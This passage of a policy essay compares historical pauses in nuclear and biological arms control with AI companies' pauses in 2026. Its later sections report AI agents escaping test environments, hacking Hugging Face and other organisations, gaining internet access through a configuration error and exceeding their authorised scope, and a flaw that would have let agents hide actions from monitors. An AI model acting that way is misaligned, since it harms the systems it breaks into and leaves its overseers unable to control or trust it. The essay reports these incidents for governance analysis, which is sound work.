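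None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions. Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of research by the historian David Holloway, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. FAS, an association of American scientists, cited estimates in 1994 that spies had saved the Soviet Union about two years. These estimates imply that espionage shortened the American monopoly by roughly a third. They are judgements about what would have happened without spying, and the record of that spying is still growing. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the American bomb project only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan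 Nuclear Project* (2019).

Stolen designs were useful because Soviet physicists already understood most of the science. Holloway thinks they developed the hydrogen bomb independently. In November 1955, three years after the Americans, they tested a two-stage design, the type both countries came to rely on.

The lag also depended on when the Soviet Union started in earnest. Its leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project during the war but gave their own scientists little support, partly because Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make them waste money. Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to tell his chief nuclear scientist to ask for whatever he liked, much as commercial imitators wait for a rival's launch. The Soviet Union then took about four years to build a bomb.

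The United States gained less from its monopoly than it had hoped. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin knew from Fuchs that it had few. He took a harder line in negotiations to show that he was not afraid. According to Holloway, the Americans never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions.

In 1946 the United States also offered to give up the monopoly. It presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have disposed of their bombs only once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted them to destroy the bombs first, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, so better terms might not have helped.

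### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and people around the world were protesting radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing, just after finishing a large series. The Americans and the British tested through the summer, then offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva. After two more Soviet tests, on November 1 and 3, all three countries stopped.

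No treaty bound the countries that had paused nuclear testing. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the West did.

Meanwhile the talks stalled over underground tests. New American data showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying.

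France had not joined the moratorium. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960, and three more by April 1961. A freeze would have left it without a tested weapon while the other three nuclear powers kept theirs, so it had little reason to wait. The Soviet government complained that a NATO country was testing during the moratorium, and later used this to justify ending it. The 1961 Berlin crisis and the Soviet military's wish to test new designs probably mattered more to that decision.

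Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume. His government announced the decision on August 30 and exploded the first bomb two days later, ending a moratorium that had lasted just under 34 months. It conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at roughly 50 megatons.

The United States was only partly prepared. Its laboratories had kept designing weapons and had run small experiments with almost no nuclear yield, and it resumed underground testing on September 15. But it was not ready to test in the atmosphere and did not start until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

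The surprise did little lasting damage to the American lead. The United States had about nine times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961 and carried out nearly 100 tests the next year. The Soviet Union did obtain data on very large bombs and high-altitude explosions that the Americans had to catch up on. It could choose when to end the moratorium and prepare in secret, though it could not hide the tests themselves. A country with a smaller lead might have suffered more.

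Negotiators then came close to a ban on all tests. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, but neither would move further. That August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Governments could detect an atmospheric test from a distance by collecting radioactive debris, as the United States had done with the first Soviet bomb in 1949. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests.

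None of the three original members is known to have tested in the atmosphere since, though some underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders. The treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed weapons development. The United States alone conducted about 700 underground tests after 1963. The treaty was easy to keep partly because it let its members continue developing weapons, the work they valued most. France and China did not sign. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980.

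### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought these weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. They also saw that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weaker countries more than the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

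The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed weapons under cover of civilian medical and agricultural research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, work that the Berg letter had asked scientists to defer.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention from the time the treaty took effect in 1975. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin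 admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The United States gave up its lead in biological weapons and the Soviet Union took the lead, but there is no sign that this gave it any military or political advantage. The Americans could safely stop alone because they thought the weapons were worth little. Their example did not persuade Soviet officials, many of whom believed that the American programme had continued in secret. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

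Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over an inspection system. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets.

### When restraint between states holds

These cases suggest that a pause between states holds where each side can see a breach, or where neither gains much by cheating. Gan's illustrative payoffs (2.5 each if both countries pause, 1.0 each if both race, and 3.2 for a country that races alone) show how good detection has to be. Suppose that a country detects its rival's cheating with probability *p* and immediately starts racing too. On average the cheat then gets

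3.2 − 2.2*p*

which is less than 2.5 once *p* is above about 0.32. With these invented numbers, one chance in three of discovery is enough to deter cheating.

This result depends on a fast response. If the cheat gains a head start before its rival can react, so that it gets 2.0 instead of 1.0 when discovered, the necessary probability of discovery rises to about 0.58. In 1961 everyone knew about the Soviet tests at once, but the United States took almost eight months to start its own atmospheric series. A country that pauses can therefore protect itself by staying ready to resume, although its rival may see those preparations as a plan to cheat.

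Detection matters less when cheating brings little benefit, as the Americans judged was true of biological weapons. But one government can easily misjudge how much another values a weapon. The Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth a large secret programme, even though they already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

### Did the treaties restrain most countries?

Most countries kept to arms agreements for decades, so it may be unfair to judge the agreements by their worst violations. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2025 there were nine.

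Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Six countries probably had the bomb by then, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built one since, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. New nuclear powers appeared about once every four years before the treaty and about once every 14 years after it. Of the four newcomers, only North Korea had joined the treaty before building a bomb.

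The treaty does not fully explain these figures. Countries that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to join, and many could rely on American or Soviet protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Inspections had gaps too. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. But the figures are hard to explain if such agreements are worthless, and this treaty, unlike the biological weapons treaty, included a way to check compliance.

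The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It let five countries keep theirs, and the American and Soviet stockpiles grew to more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Its record is good evidence that leading states can agree to keep others out, but much weaker evidence about whether they will restrain themselves.

Figures for biological weapons are less informative. Nobody carries out routine inspections, so the number of known violators is only a minimum. Nearly 190 countries have joined the convention, and only a few are known to have broken it, including the Soviet Union and South Africa. The American government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today, which Russia denies.

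### How AI researchers use this history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

The works disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord argues from Soviet espionage that rivals would learn the leading AI developers' main ideas and stay close behind, so the leaders should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. The American nuclear monopoly is mixed evidence for this, since it lasted four years despite the spies. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage the trust that countries need to cooperate.

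The Baruch Plan is usually cited as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's advantage. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from the plan, because it shows that governments will briefly consider radical ideas after a shock.

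Hatz argues that nuclear history can help even though AI is a very different technology. It provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works criticise the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", for example, because software is harder to monitor than uranium. Others would have inspectors track computer chips instead, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes.

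The review's favourable view of the analogy partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. She excluded any that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI, which probably removed some of the analogy's critics. The review also mentions the Biological Weapons Convention only in passing and does not discuss the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, although rival states did pause testing under the moratorium, whereas the Baruch Plan never took effect.

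## What have the AI industry's own pauses shown so far?

AI companies have a short record on pauses. In 2023 they carried on after a public call to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work, without any promise that competitors would do the same.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

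No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it may have temporarily met the letter's terms for its own reasons.

The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 asked for restraint in their own experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, so its supporters could only ask others to stop.

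The threshold would also have treated companies unequally. OpenAI could not have trained anything better than GPT-4, while its competitors could have kept working until they matched it. In December 2023, about nine months after GPT-4's release, Google presented its largest Gemini model as better than GPT-4 on most tests. If OpenAI had a nine-month lead and its competitors advanced at the pace it had set, a six-month pause would have left it three months ahead. The pause would therefore have been less demanding for OpenAI than it seemed, although nobody could have known this at the time.

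### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Later in 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

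The newsletter Transformer headlined its account of the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition leaves very little of the promise. Amodei says that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a significant lead when it needed to stop. But nobody had tested the old promise, and it would have protected no one if Anthropic had broken it under pressure.

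### What stopped in 2026

The first pause of 2026 followed an accident. In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents broke out of the test environment and hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

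OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

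OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. On August 7 it said it was slowing Astra's release. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

Anthropic at first took the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on August 14 the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber tests and suspended its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

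OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives October 1 as the end of the pause, which puts its start on September 20. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

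During that pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

In November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model, the longest delay for which either company has given a length. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast body of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

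| Date in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Other research and work on products |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not published | The attack and early evidence about Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
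| August 7 to September 3 | Astra's release, and work on it that fell short of new security rules | 27 days from announcement to release | Astra's possible hacking ability | Work on Astra that met the rules |
| Disclosed August 31 | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and external cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments | Break-ins by its models during tests | Training outside those environments |
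| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and tests and internal use of them with tools | 11 days | A research model's access to the internet | Work on less capable models |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Poor results in internal safety tests | The rollout of the original Astra |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No incident | Smaller-scale research |

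Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But neither company has stopped all AI development, and each chose what its pause covered. Outsiders know what stopped mainly from the companies' own statements.

### How the companies used the time

The companies found plenty to do in 2026, although Amodei had objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that nobody could have used the extra months. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its monitoring, which now examines a model's internal activity as the model works and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about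 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

In September OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses this exposed before it resumed training. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses.

Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow, including people who led work on capabilities.

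Most of these improvements are in security, where a few weeks can make a real difference. Progress is slower on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. On September 6, after the first pause had ended, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two weeks later, OpenAI had to stop again, so the first pause had evidently not fixed everything, although the September incident was much smaller than the attack in July.

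### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *People must remain in control of the future*, a November statement by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither document gives a figure. The November statement also argues for shared standards that would stop careful companies from falling behind, so OpenAI has a reason to stress what it lost.

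There is little public evidence of a loss. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, but nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have appeared. In early September Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general capability index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, two newer Anthropic models were ahead. OpenAI's second pause can't explain this, because Anthropic released the stronger of the two on September 22, only two days after the pause began.

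Pausing does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's revenue either. Press reports put its annual rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Even if both figures are right, they mostly reflect sales of models that OpenAI had finished before it paused, and any loss of revenue from delayed research would come later.

A pause can also benefit the company that makes it. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed them if there had been no pause.

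The formula L − rP gives a rough idea of how much of its lead a company could have lost during these pauses. The table's figures apply if the pausing company stopped completely and its follower moved at the company's previous pace (r = 1).

| Lead before the pause | After 11 days | After two weeks | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 0.5 months | Follower 0.4 months ahead |
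| 3 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 7 months | 6.6 months | 6.5 months | 5.6 months |

The gap between American and Chinese models averages seven months, according to Epoch AI, and leads between American companies are plausibly shorter. A six-week stop would hardly change the order between the two countries, but the company that stopped could lose first place at home. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for this reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

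The real losses are probably smaller than those in the table. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. If half of its normal progress continues during the six-week pause, Anthropic loses three weeks.

Losses of this size are too small to measure, because estimates of the Chinese lag vary by several months and a single release can move a company up or down the rankings overnight. The two companies' restrictions also overlapped in the summer, so neither was competing with a rival working entirely as usual. Both chose when to pause and what to exempt, so they probably chose pauses they could tolerate. These pauses therefore show that a leading AI company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without an obvious commercial disaster. Nobody has tried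 a six-month halt, which would be a different matter.

Anthropic's delay may be better evidence, because Google has shown no sign of waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

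### Amodei's case for a speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

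The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei warns that some useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, since regulators tend to distrust rivals who agree to hold back, as they did when drug companies paid generic companies to delay their versions.

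By November Amodei was asking for a law because he no longer thought self-regulation was enough, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants compulsory risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, followed by independent tests. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power, but does not say in the essay where they should be set.

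The most novel proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

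How much research time a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that goes without it for 60 to 90 days loses the equivalent of 12 to 18 days' work. If it would double the speed of research, the loss rises to the full 60 to 90 days. The rule therefore slows companies little today, but it would slow them most when AI had become good at building its successors, and they would then be most tempted to evade it.

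Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while all this happens. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, and wants to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves little room for repeated delays unless the controls work as he hopes.

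### How rivals and governments responded

Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, and that Altman, too, agreed to admit independent evaluators. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* was already circulating among employees of the leading laboratories. Axios observes that the frontier companies had all come to prefer the milder word "pacing". ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had on its own delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

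In their November statement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI could surpass people, with new safeguards required at each stage. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI now publishes its own scores over time. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but scores from different companies mean little unless the companies all test on the same text and no model was trained on it.

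AI developers seem far from agreeing on the details. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will struggle to get every frontier developer to accept one of them.

The American government rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, and President Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In September it also reached a voluntary agreement with leading companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

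China's state-run *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The criticism is partly fair, since the plan includes tighter controls on chips for China. But each government is using the other's expected behaviour as a reason to continue, as in the version of the race where each side would rather pause but fears the other will cheat.

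Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, newsletter post, 2026), so American policy may change. Some of them want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

### Should one company stop alone?

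Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

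Some people think a company with such beliefs should stop, whatever its rivals do. They argue that if a leading laboratory halted for three months and let outsiders verify it, governments would be alarmed and other companies would face heavy pressure to follow. Three months might also be too short for the companies behind it to catch up. Opponents reply that a company can do this only once, and that it is unlikely to start a global pause.

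The events of 2026 give the opponents some support. Anthropic did not announce a matching pause when OpenAI stopped part of its training in August, and Google kept releasing models in the autumn. But OpenAI had not asked anyone to join it, and its pauses were too brief to put much pressure on others. A public halt by a company that demanded the same from its rivals might have more effect.

Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front because he thinks a leading company has more influence. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then often become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it still works to some extent for a company that is not in first place.

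Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that concession to argue that Anthropic has less reason to push the frontier forward if it can influence others from second place. He also thinks that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so a race towards them is a poor reason to speed up AI development.

### Do the leaders benefit from a slowdown?

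Other critics doubt the leaders' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf also said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing in history.

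Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about the November plan. He thinks rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let the incumbents write them and then keep others out. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says technology companies have often asked for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. His example is OpenAI, which tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

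Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this suspicion well. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company looking mainly for legal protection would ask for the opposite. His rules would also exempt smaller companies, though a newcomer would have to meet them once it reached the frontier, when it could probably afford to comply.

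Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, whereas Anthropic's evaluators work inside the company at its invitation. If the evaluators earn much less than the staff around them, they may soon want jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

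The first results from outside evaluators are mixed. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

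## Where do the comparisons with AI break down?

The table compares AI with drugs, gene splicing and nuclear weapons on six features that affect how long a lead lasts and whether a pause can hold.

| Feature | Drugs | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Makers of copies | All researchers, including the leaders | Mostly states without the weapons | Chinese developers by law, leading companies by choice |
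| What enforces it | Patents and the FDA's approval requirement | Colleagues' opinion, then conditions on NIH grants | Treaties, inspections and the threat of a response | Export controls and the companies' own decisions |
| Cost of copying | Up to $20 million for a generic, against more than $1.5 billion for a new drug | Low for a skilled laboratory | High, because bomb material requires huge plants | Almost nothing for published weights, high for an independent equivalent |
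| Visibility of breaches | High, because copies are on public sale | Low until somebody publishes | High for tests in the atmosphere, low for secret programmes | Low for most training, higher for the largest data centres |
| Money at stake | More than $20 billion a year for the best-selling drugs | Little in 1974 | Mostly government spending | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Can a release be undone? | Mostly, once courts stop sales and stocks run out | No, if an organism spreads | States can dismantle weapons but not forget how to build them | Yes for a model on its developer's computers, no for published weights |

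Of the cases compared, AI involves the most money and has some of the weakest enforcement. Export controls are legally binding, but the leading companies have paused only when they chose to.

### Are open-weight models like generic drugs?

Tunguz, a technology investor, writes that AI has reached its "generic drug moment". He compares DeepSeek's V3 model to own-brand ibuprofen, which works as well as the branded pill but costs much less.

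In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson makes the more careful claim that open-weight models affect prices as generic drugs do. Dozens of companies host these models, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading laboratories charge for the same amount of text. If those laboratories raised their prices fivefold, many customers would switch. That threat keeps prices down even for customers who never use an open-weight model.

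The comparison also holds for the cost of copying. A follower that distils a rival's model, or adopts methods others have already proved, pays much less than the pioneer did. The pioneer then has to move on to something better, as AbbVie did when Humira was about to lose its protection.

An AI developer has far less time than a drug maker before copies arrive. Drugs average about 13 or 14 years on the market before a generic appears, while Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so the drug's lead is more than 20 times as long. Tunguz exaggerates the difference by contrasting two decades for drugs with weeks for AI.

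The law explains much of that gap. No statute gives a new AI model a period in which nobody else may sell an equivalent. A developer can patent a particular method, but competitors can often find another, and trade secret law forbids theft but not independent discovery. Competitors also don't need a regulator's approval for each model they sell. However, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it once Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The ban held back the original developer without preventing others from copying the model.

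An open-weight model that matches a rival's test scores is more like a different molecule for the same disease than a generic in the FDA's sense, because two AI models with equal average scores can differ greatly on a particular task. Mounjaro, for example, is a different molecule from semaglutide, and it dominated the Indian market before semaglutide generics arrived. A generic company stops once it has matched the original drug, but a different molecule can be better. AI followers also do their own research, so they can overtake a leader that pauses.

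Leading AI companies also hide their methods instead of publishing them in patents, so a follower may have to rediscover what a generic drug company could look up.

The supply of open-weight models is less secure than the supply of generic drugs. Anyone may make a drug once its patent expires, but a new open-weight model appears only if a developer pays to train it and then gives it away. Alderson thinks developers are becoming less willing to do so. Meta did not publish the weights of its Muse Spark models, and Alibaba offers some models only through its own service. The licence for another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, requires large commercial users to display its name.

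Published model weights, however, stay public. When a court stopped Apotex from selling generic Plavix, pharmacies eventually ran out of its pills, but people can keep copying a computer file. *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out that published weights are available to everyone, including criminals and hostile states.

### What did gene splicing have that AI lacks?

Few companies can train a frontier model today, just as few laboratories could splice genes in 1974. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research they want to restrict. That is still far more than the 150 or so people who met at Asilomar, and many of these AI researchers work for competing companies.

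Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so no agency can enforce rules by withholding grants, as the NIH could. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so a company that pauses may still have to pay for chips it planned to use for training, whereas biologists who deferred an experiment in 1974 had no comparable bills.

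Biologists could also contain the hazard by using weakened bacteria, and a company could grow its bacteria in a closed tank and sell only the insulin. AI developers isolate their models during tests, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents found ways out. Developers also have a commercial reason to connect a model to other systems, because it is most useful when it can act on them.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) adds that biologists broadly agreed the risks were real, while AI researchers do not. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many researchers are therefore worried, but they are far from agreeing. Opinion could still change. The incidents of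 2026 made AI look more dangerous, whereas research in the late 1970s made gene splicing look safer.

### Are AI chips like plutonium?

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. People who want similar controls on AI usually propose tracking AI chips.

Chips are a promising choice because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex.

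But chips have many more legitimate uses than plutonium, and companies have already bought enormous numbers of them. A company can use the same chip to answer customers' questions one day and to train a new model the next. Most nuclear power stations, by contrast, run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, which helps inspectors tell peaceful work from military work.

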